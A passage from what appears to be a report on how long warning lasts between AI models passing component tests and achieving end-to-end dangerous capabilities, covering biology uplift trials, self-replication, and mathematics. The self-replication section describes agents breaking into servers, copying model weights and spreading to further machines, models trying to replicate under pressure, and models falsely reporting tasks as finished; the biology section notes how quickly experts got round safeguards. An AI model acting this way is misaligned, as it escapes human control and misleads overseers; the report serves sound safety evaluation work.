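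Other forecasts give shorter lead times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data on the share of research that Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, about ten months after it led 26%, and could come close to full automation by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

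Such extrapolations assume that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first. METR's finding that models could not design a single useful evaluation is evidence against this, at least for the models of late 2026. But a constant doubling time may overstate the wait if AI speeds up its own development. Five doublings of 3.6 months each take 18 months, but if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, they would take about 15 months.

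## Biology: from expert-level answers to laboratory work

Biology has no safe equivalent of a cyber range, since a full test would produce a real weapon. Evaluators instead use computer-based tests and laboratory trials in which people do harmless work that needs similar skills.

End-to-end success in biology also differs from that in software, because a language model cannot handle samples and a person or a robot has to do the physical work. Most evaluations therefore test whether a model can supply the expertise that a novice lacks. Researchers call the improvement in performance "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. End-to-end success means that AI makes novices far more likely to complete the whole job.

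### Tests on a computer

AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 38%. Models first beat them in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than the experts.

Other skills followed over the next 18 months. In mid-2024, a model first outperformed experts at troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed and how to fix it. In late 2024, models began to write feasible protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AISI graded the protocols on a ten-point scale and confirmed in a laboratory that some worked. Troubleshooting from photographs took until mid-2025.

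AI models reached expert level later on a separate test of troubleshooting. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories and excludes openly hazardous material. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously done so.

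A model can beat the experts and still be wrong about half the time, because the questions are very hard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' score as 21.1% on the part of the test without images. A novice may act on a wrong answer that an expert might notice and ask about again.

Models have also done well on longer computer tasks. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), the leading AI agents matched or exceeded experts on multi-step tasks that combine biology with software. Models do worse when they have to decide which experiments to run. *TwinLab-Bench* (November 2026) had models design their own experiments in simulated copies of real laboratories, and the best model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could rule out the alternatives.

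AI helps novices with written tasks. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with a group that used only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean 54% of the AI group did. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study of 57 novices in which those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done on a computer.

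### The Active Site trial

The largest trial to test this expectation ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

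The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site gave them goals but no instructions or guidance, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. All the participants had received four hours of training in using AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

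| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, shown in the first row. Among all participants, the difference in cell growing narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, and the AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

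The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and professional forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI raised success 1.42-fold on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32-fold on the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). Since 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence, the second estimate implies a success rate of about 9% with AI, or 16% at the top of the interval, so most novices would still fail.

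AI helped more with partial progress. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend, although it was not statistically significant.

The trial was closer to a set of demanding component tests, and even someone who finished all three core tasks would not have completed an end-to-end task. Participants did each task separately, in a laboratory Active Site had already equipped and stocked, and the DNA task was easier than usual.

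Smaller laboratory trials do not contradict this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a 2025 Anthropic trial with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift, and a ten-person pilot in which the AI group did somewhat better, though the numbers were too small to support a conclusion.

### Hands-on skill or bad advice

The obvious explanation for the small effect is that participants were limited by practical technique, which people learn mostly by watching and doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the people who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, discussed in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

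If practical technique is the bottleneck, better answers from newer models will do little to shorten the lead time, but the task results only partly fit this explanation. Active Site expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends heavily on technique, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Results were much worse on the DNA task, which begins with a design problem that people can solve entirely on a computer.

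In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks in November 2026. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who had requested the right materials for the DNA task, but the notebooks showed that many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people went into their last attempt with a design that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count, which had suggested that most people failed at the bench.

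These figures allow a rough estimate of what better advice could have achieved. Sixty people in the AI group got far enough to request materials. If all of them had started from a sound design and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the DNA task instead of 12. If the other core tasks had gone as before, the number completing all three would have risen from four to about eight, or roughly 10% of the group, which is 1.6 times the internet group's rate. The estimate is probably too high for the DNA task, since people who chose the right design may also have been better at lab work, but it leaves out any help a better model would give with the other tasks.

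Bad advice therefore explains part of the small effect. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the 2025 models did much worse with poorly written questions. The users were also inexperienced. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although models had just begun to outperform experts at troubleshooting from images.

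AISI reports results more favourable to AI assistance from its unpublished studies, in which novices with AI succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This correlation could mean that practice with AI helps, or that the most determined participants used it more and worked harder. The Active Site trial is better evidence on the size of the effect because it had a comparison group.

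People who lack practical skill can also have machines do the work. In *ABC-Bench*, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a harmless laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. OpenAI's safety tests for GPT-6.2 Astra went further, but only in simulation. The model had to plan and carry out the equivalent of several weeks of work on three harmless organisms and recover from mistakes without help. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI acknowledging that it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result on this test.

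People with scientific training need less help from a model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses, but they still had to guide it because its judgement was limited. As with network attacks, the lead time is shorter for anyone who can supply the missing steps. The Active Site trial recruited only novices, so it cannot show how much shorter the lead time is for experts.

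### Safeguards before proof

Developers acted before they had laboratory results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, including tighter security against theft of the model and filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was capable enough to require these protections, but applied them because it could not rule this out, whereas it had ruled it out for earlier models.

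*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports that part of the evidence came from a trial of how much the models helped people, in which Opus 4 had an uplift ratio of 2.53. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released the same day without the new protections, had a ratio of 1.70.

Three months later, the novices in the Active Site trial had used Opus 4 without the filters and done no better on the main outcome. This does not show that the precaution was a mistake, because the trial could not exclude an uplift as large as the one Anthropic had measured on its own task, and waiting for the trial would have taken too long. The results came out on 18 February 2026, almost nine months after Opus 4's release, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Active Site took close to eight months from the first session to publication, so a government that required such a trial before triggering a conditional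 halt would have to add that much to the time for enforcement.

The safeguards made misuse harder but did not prevent it. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, the second of which had much stronger protection against biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find a method that reliably got around the first model's safeguards, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. AISI found such a method for every system it tested.

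Filters are also much easier to justify on uncertain evidence than a halt. If the component tests exaggerate the danger, filters do little harm beyond wrongly refusing some requests, and the developer can loosen them. An unnecessary halt would do far more harm, so governments would probably demand stronger evidence before ordering one. In biology, that evidence becomes available late.

### The minimum lead time

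Nobody has publicly observed end-to-end success in biology, so the lead time is censored, meaning that only a minimum is known. That minimum runs to the last date on which someone tested for success and did not find it. For novices in a laboratory, that date is 22 August 2025, when the Active Site trial ended. In their November 2026 reanalysis, Rodriguez and colleagues still treated trials with more advanced models as future work.

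The stopping threshold has to be a large increase over what novices can do with the internet alone, because five people in the internet group completed the core tasks without AI. A fivefold increase is a reasonable choice, since the trial's estimates rule out an increase that large from the models of mid-2025. The estimates do not rule out a twofold increase, so if governments consider a doubling dangerous, those models may already have reached the threshold, and the trial does not support any minimum lead time.

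| Component success | Date | Minimum lead time to a fivefold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Models beat PhD-level experts on written questions (AISI) | early 2024 | about 19 months |
| Models beat experts at troubleshooting (AISI) | mid-2024 | about 14 months |
| Models write feasible protocols (AISI) | late 2024 | about 9 months |
| o3 outperforms 94% of virologists at troubleshooting | April 2025 | 4 months |
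| Models beat experts at troubleshooting from images (AISI) | mid-2025 | 2 months at most |

The participants worked mainly with models released by June 2025, because they had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Each minimum would be about two months shorter if measured to the release of those models instead of the end of the trial. The minimum after o3 is barely one model generation, from o3 to GPT-5.

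No novice is publicly known to have made a biological weapon with the help of AI, but that is much weaker evidence than a trial in which 77 people spent eight weeks trying to do similar work. Few people try to make such a weapon, safeguards stop some of those who do, and a successful group might keep its work secret. The minimum lead time after o3 therefore stays at four months, rather than the roughly 20 months given by counting up to December 2026.

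A new trial could narrow the range considerably. If Active Site repeated the experiment with the models of December 2026 and again ruled out a fivefold uplift, the minimum lead time, counted from o3, would rise to 20 months or more. If it found a fivefold uplift, the case would no longer be censored, and the lead time would be between four months and the time from o3 to the new result. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a fivefold result would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

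## Self-replication: a capability tested in parts by design

A model that could copy itself onto new machines and keep running there would be hard to shut down, because someone would have to find and stop every copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an AI agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the software that runs the model and lets it act.

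A language model cannot normally read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, but an agent with access to the file that holds them could copy it. One copy poses little danger by itself. To spread, each copy also needs more computing power and has to keep running when people try to stop it.

### Four parts

*RepliBench*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2025, tests the parts of self-replication separately, in closed environments and where possible with simulated versions of outside services. This is safer than a fully realistic test, which would release a model onto the internet to find out whether anyone could stop it. The institute chose the parts by adapting fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from a failure to the conditions that would cause it. The four parts are obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing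 power, deploying copies on new machines, and persisting there.

The benchmark has 20 families of tasks. The announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the text and 86 in a diagram. The UK AI Security Institute designed the tasks to support arguments that a model cannot replicate itself. As with other component tests, a model that passes every task may still be unable to replicate itself from start to finish.

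The institute scored seven models by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is a generous measure, since a model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would score just over 50%. The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when given only the hardest version of each task.

Models were good at renting computing power and handling payments, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies use. They also struggled to obtain model weights protected by realistic security and to set up copies that would keep running.

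Some failures had little to do with skill. Models reported tasks as finished without doing anything, or identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue. These failures lower the component scores, so a lead time measured from those scores may start too late.

The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 trends report included 11 simplified tasks from RepliBench, on which the best score had passed 60% by summer 2025. These scores are average success rates, a stricter measure than pass@10, so they can't be compared directly with the April figures. The pattern was similar, though, with models doing best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at deploying copies and persisting.

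### The first complete chains

Other evaluators tested the whole task and recorded how far each attempt got. Google DeepMind did this in 2024, when it tested its Gemini 1.0 models on self-replication tasks divided into milestones. It found no strong dangerous capabilities.

Two years later, researchers at Palisade Research used milestones to test a much more complete chain. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), they asked agents to break into a server, copy a model and its software onto it, and get the copy running. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Earlier experiments had left out the break-in. In one, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70% of attempts when researchers gave it direct access to the target. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* argued that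 an early result did not technically meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication, even though the system had copied its weights and scaffolding and adapted to errors.

The Palisade results show rapid improvement from one Claude model to the next. The table gives the share of attempts that reached each stage, excluding refusals.

| Model | Release | Controlled the server | Copied the weights | Working copy |
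|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

Opus 4 usually failed to copy the weights, whereas Opus 4.5 usually copied them but could not get the copy to respond. An average over the milestones would have hidden where each model failed. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, did so in 33% of attempts.

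These closed models had no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them copy an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead of themselves. The closed models' results therefore measure how well they can copy a model.

Smaller open-weight models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts (33%). In a separate demonstration, it started on one machine and spread to three more, on three continents, with each new copy breaking into the next machine. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. Air and colleagues believe they were the first to show a model breaking into a machine and replicating itself from start to finish.

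The demonstration does not show how reliable such chains are. In a more controlled series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and about 6% for the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would reach a third copy.

A replicator can spread even if many of its attempts fail, as long as its copies can try again. Suppose each attempt produces a working copy with probability *p*, and each copy makes *m* attempts before someone stops it. Each copy then leaves *pm* successors on average, and the number of copies grows if *pm* is greater than 1. Growth therefore requires more than 20 attempts per copy at a success rate of 5%, and more than three at 33%. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports a similar effect in an isolated test network. Individual attacks were unreliable, but the copies kept returning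 to difficult targets until an attack succeeded.

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in the researchers' own simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models continued to improve at their historical rate, they would catch up by the end of 2026, less than three months later.

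Qwen3.6-27B is smaller than that and had already completed Palisade's chain in May, so the two tests evidently differ in what they require. Zhou and Freeman were interested in replication on cheap household devices such as television boxes, while Palisade's targets were servers with powerful AI chips. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) objected that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

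Palisade's test was also far from real conditions. Each target had a single, simple weakness and no defences. The researchers supplied the machines and told the agents which one to attack. The agents did not have to earn money or pass an identity check, and nobody tried to shut the copies down. Palisade observed a complete chain of copying, but not a model that could support itself and stay out of human control.

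### The lead times

The lead time depends on whether the end point is copying in a simplified test or replication in real conditions.

| Start | End | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Best model above 50% in 15 of 20 RepliBench families (April 2025) | Opus 4 copies another model in 2 of 36 attempts (released May 2025) | 1 month |
| Opus 4 controls the server in every attempt (May 2025) | Opus 4.6 copies another model in 81% of attempts (February 2026) | 9 months |
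| Best model above 50% in 15 of 20 RepliBench families (April 2025) | Palisade reports that Qwen3.6-27B has copied itself (May 2026) | 12 months |
| Best model above 50% in 15 of 20 RepliBench families (April 2025) | Replication in real conditions (not yet observed) | at least 6 months |

The nine-month figure is the most reliable, because Palisade gave the two Claude models the same task with the same tools. It measures the time between one model mastering the first half of the chain and a later one usually completing all of it. A government that had waited until a model could also copy the weights in most attempts would have had three months of lead time, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

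The one-month figure measures the lead time to Opus 4's release, but Palisade did not publish the result until May 2026. For nearly a year, a model that could occasionally complete the chain was in use, and governments had no published test showing this. Palisade did not test models older than Opus 4, so some of them might also have been able to complete the chain. If so, the lead time from RepliBench would be zero or negative.

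No successful replication in real conditions has been reported, so only a minimum lead time can be given. That minimum is six months, counted to October 2025, the cut-off for the models that the institute's trends report judged unlikely to succeed. No full test supports that judgement, so this minimum is less well supported than the one for biology. Counting to December 2026 would give a minimum of more than 19 months, but that assumes somebody would have noticed and reported a success.

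While models got better at replication, developers gave it less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first required stricter safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication. The 2024 version reduced this capability to a checkpoint that did not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for stricter safeguards. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category in 2025, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. A conditional halt triggered by self-replication could not rely on these policies to establish that a model can self-replicate.

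### What a list of parts can miss

The identity check, which models failed most clearly in RepliBench, was irrelevant to the first complete self-replication chains. An agent that rents a server may have to prove who it is, but the agents in Palisade's test took over servers instead of renting them. An open-weight model also does not have to get past a developer's security to obtain its own weights. In some of Palisade's runs, agents downloaded a public copy, although nobody had suggested it.

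The UK AI Security Institute allowed for this by limiting its conclusion to the route to replication it was considering, but that caveat is easily lost when a test result reaches a government. A model may pass every part and still be harmless for some time if the list of parts omits a necessary step. Omitting a whole route is worse for anyone relying on the test as a warning, because a model could then fail a part and already be dangerous.

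Some steps exist only when the component tasks are joined. Qwen3.5-122B would have run out of working memory if one agent had done the whole job, so Palisade had one agent break into the server and then hand over to a second, which did the copying. The first agent gained full control in 64% of attempts, but the second went on to find the model files in only 26%. More attempts failed at this handover than at any other step, and separate tests of breaking in and copying would not have covered it. Better scaffolding might remove much of the problem without any change to the model.

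Palisade left out another step by giving each agent its target. In the real world, a replicator would have to find machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run it. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main bottleneck.

A list of skills also doesn't show whether a model would try to replicate. The UK AI Security Institute had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. However, Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a group of servers. A person who deliberately releases a replicator can supply the motive, the money and the first machine, so the lead time is shorter for deliberate release than for a model acting on its own.

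Test conditions can distort the comparison in either direction. RepliBench's tasks were simpler than the corresponding real actions, and a real replicator would have to perform those actions in sequence without being noticed. Avoiding notice is hard to test separately because it makes every other step harder. But Palisade's undefended servers were in some ways easier than RepliBench's tasks, some of which put realistic protections around model weights. The 12 months between RepliBench and Palisade's report therefore do not measure how long models took to learn to combine the steps. If Palisade had used targets as well protected as RepliBench's, the interval would probably have been longer.

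Other obstacles depend partly on factors outside the model. Whether a model passes an identity check depends on how strict the check is and whether a human accomplice can take it instead. The institute also expected models to do much better on the institute's check once they could use newer image generators. Powerful hardware is also becoming less necessary. Qwen3.5-122B required two data-centre chips, while Qwen3.6-27B ran on one and is small enough for high-end consumer hardware. In the Anthropic tests, a model with 9 billion parameters ran on eight of nine types of device.

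Governments can strengthen some of these obstacles, for example by requiring cloud companies to verify their customers. That could extend the lead time even after models have passed every component test, but only for replicators that need to buy computing power.

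## Mathematics and puzzles: from benchmark problems to open conjectures

Mathematics is harmless, and the start and end of the lead time are public and well dated. The component task is solving set problems with known answers, and the end-to-end task is settling an open conjecture. Settling a conjecture is harder partly because nobody can tell the solver in advance whether it is true or which approach might work.

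### The record

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Google DeepMind's model scored 35 of 42 points (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). No model solved the sixth and last problem, usually the hardest.

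Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of much harder problems whose answers a program can check. When it launched in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of them. The top score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In July, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg pointed out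 in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* that one counterexample is a smaller achievement than a proof of the conjecture would have been.

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and carries a million-dollar prize. In October it released hundreds of results at once. OpenAI counted 372, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), while Williams counts 706. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found the proof with an internal version of Claude.

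| Start | End | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% on FrontierMath (November 2024) | Riemann hypothesis proved (November 2026) | 24 months |
| Olympiad gold (July 2025) | Unit distance conjecture disproved (May 2026) | 10 months |
| Olympiad gold (July 2025) | Navier–Stokes problem solved (September 2026) | 14 months |
| Olympiad gold (July 2025) | Riemann hypothesis proved (November 2026) | 16 months |
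| 40% on FrontierMath (end of 2025) | Unit distance conjecture disproved (May 2026) | 5 months |
| 40% on FrontierMath (end of 2025) | Riemann hypothesis proved (November 2026) | 11 months |
| 94% on FrontierMath (September 2026 at the latest) | Riemann hypothesis proved (November 2026) | at least 2 months |

The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme end point. If the concern had been that AI might make any notable discovery, the lead time from the Olympiad would have been 10 months instead of 16.

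The time-horizon formula would have predicted a much longer wait. Olympiad contestants get four and a half hours for three problems, or 90 minutes each. A problem that takes an expert a working year, about 2,000 hours, is 10.4 doublings longer, or 37 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Mathematicians had surely spent more than a year of work on the unit distance conjecture, yet a model disproved it ten months after the Olympiad. Human hours are probably a poor measure of difficulty here, because people spent most of them on approaches that failed, and AI systems can try many approaches at once.

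### Human guidance

The Riemann proof does not fully meet the definition of end-to-end success, because a person did part of the work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the work ran from 6 October to 16 November and began with a result OpenAI had just announced. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and identified the corresponding setting for the full problem. Claude then suggested decisive steps and did technical work in an area Alpöge had not mastered. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

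A less guided attempt had failed three months earlier. Anthropic reported in August that Claude could not prove the hypothesis, although it improved a known bound in a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. The later attempt had Alpöge's guidance, came after OpenAI's October result and may have used a better model, so nobody can tell which made the difference.

For an AI system working alone, the Riemann hypothesis is therefore a censored case. It will probably remain one, since later models can learn the published proof in training. OpenAI's October release is better evidence of unaided success, because the company said a single agent had produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. That release came 15 months after the Olympiad, so a strict reading of "end-to-end" lengthens the lead time to a first unaided discovery by at most five months.

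As with network attacks, the distinction matters less for misuse, because an expert can supply the missing part.

### Success rates on open problems

A list of solved problems doesn't give a success rate, because developers rarely announce failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom measured the success rates of five models on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

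The same model did far better on research problems that people had already solved. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. The problems were known to have solutions of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of them for a total of $36. The same model with extra scaffolding solved nine, for $1,888. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none.

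According to these results, AI systems have begun to solve open problems unaided but are far from doing so reliably. The 3% figure may understate their general ability, because the 68 problems had remained unsolved through several months in which AI systems solved easier ones.

A score near zero is also weak evidence that success is far away. FrontierMath scores rose from about 2% to 40% in 13 months, doubling every three months. If scores on the Erdős problems rose at that rate, they would reach 40% in about 11 months. Todd admits to having missed that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

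Models went from near zero to a perfect score even faster on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 as a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. People could solve all of them, while frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a run the foundation verified.

That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. An evaluator who used only the standard setup and a threshold of 80% would not yet have recorded a success. An eight-month interval leaves little time for a warning, whichever intermediate score one picks as the start.

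### What forecasters expected

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting political events, underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

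| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

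Forecasters were sometimes accurate over shorter periods. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast in one survey was a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

The largest error concerned the step from benchmarks to discoveries. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like those in the table's last row by December 2027, partly because Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. That amounts to overestimating the lead time. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected to wait three decades for something that took 21 months.

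Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were no better. According to Mowshowitz, the expected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and was still 2035 just before the announcement. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050.

The mathematician James Maynard, quoted by TechSpot, saw "no pathway" from the approaches in Claude's August attempt to the hypothesis itself. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof either, as Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. A proof arrived three months later. Both judgements may well have been correct, because they concerned particular techniques, but they could not be used to predict when a different approach would succeed.

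Todd's scoring is limited because Todd chose which forecasts to include and many of the misses share a cause. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's own forecasts often assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. If progress had slowed, the same forecasters might have overestimated it. The record is therefore good evidence that expert estimates of a lead time can be wrong by decades, but weaker evidence that they will always be wrong in the same direction.

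### Automatic checking

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for people to read. Lean's core program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. By the evening of the release, Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had recorded that all 175,187 files compiled and passed this check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after several independently written programs had also accepted it. By contrast, mathematicians needed months to verify the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995.

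No program can check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Lean's public library, so the community only had to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

Automatic checking also helps while a system is still working. Under the pⁿ model, a system that could not correct mistakes would need an error rate of about one per 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing 17 million correct lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also checked a shortened version of 76,000 lines, for which the same odds would still require an error rate of about one per 110,000 lines. With Lean, a system can find and repair each faulty step, so it can produce a very long proof at a much higher error rate.

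Developers can use the same checks to reward correct proofs in training. AI has also made it much easier to put mathematics into a form that computers can check. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year project to do the same.

### How far the case transfers

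Many dangerous tasks lack the clear, rapid feedback of mathematics. Network attacks come closest, because a program can detect whether a model has taken over a simulated network. The lead time from the first solved expert-level challenge to the first complete intrusion was at most 12 months, similar to the intervals in mathematics. Biology is much less like mathematics because laboratory feedback is slow.

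AI research falls between the two. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything "you can definitely test", including some of the work of improving AI. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. In that case, the parts of AI research that depend on judgement, where models remain weak, would take longer to automate.

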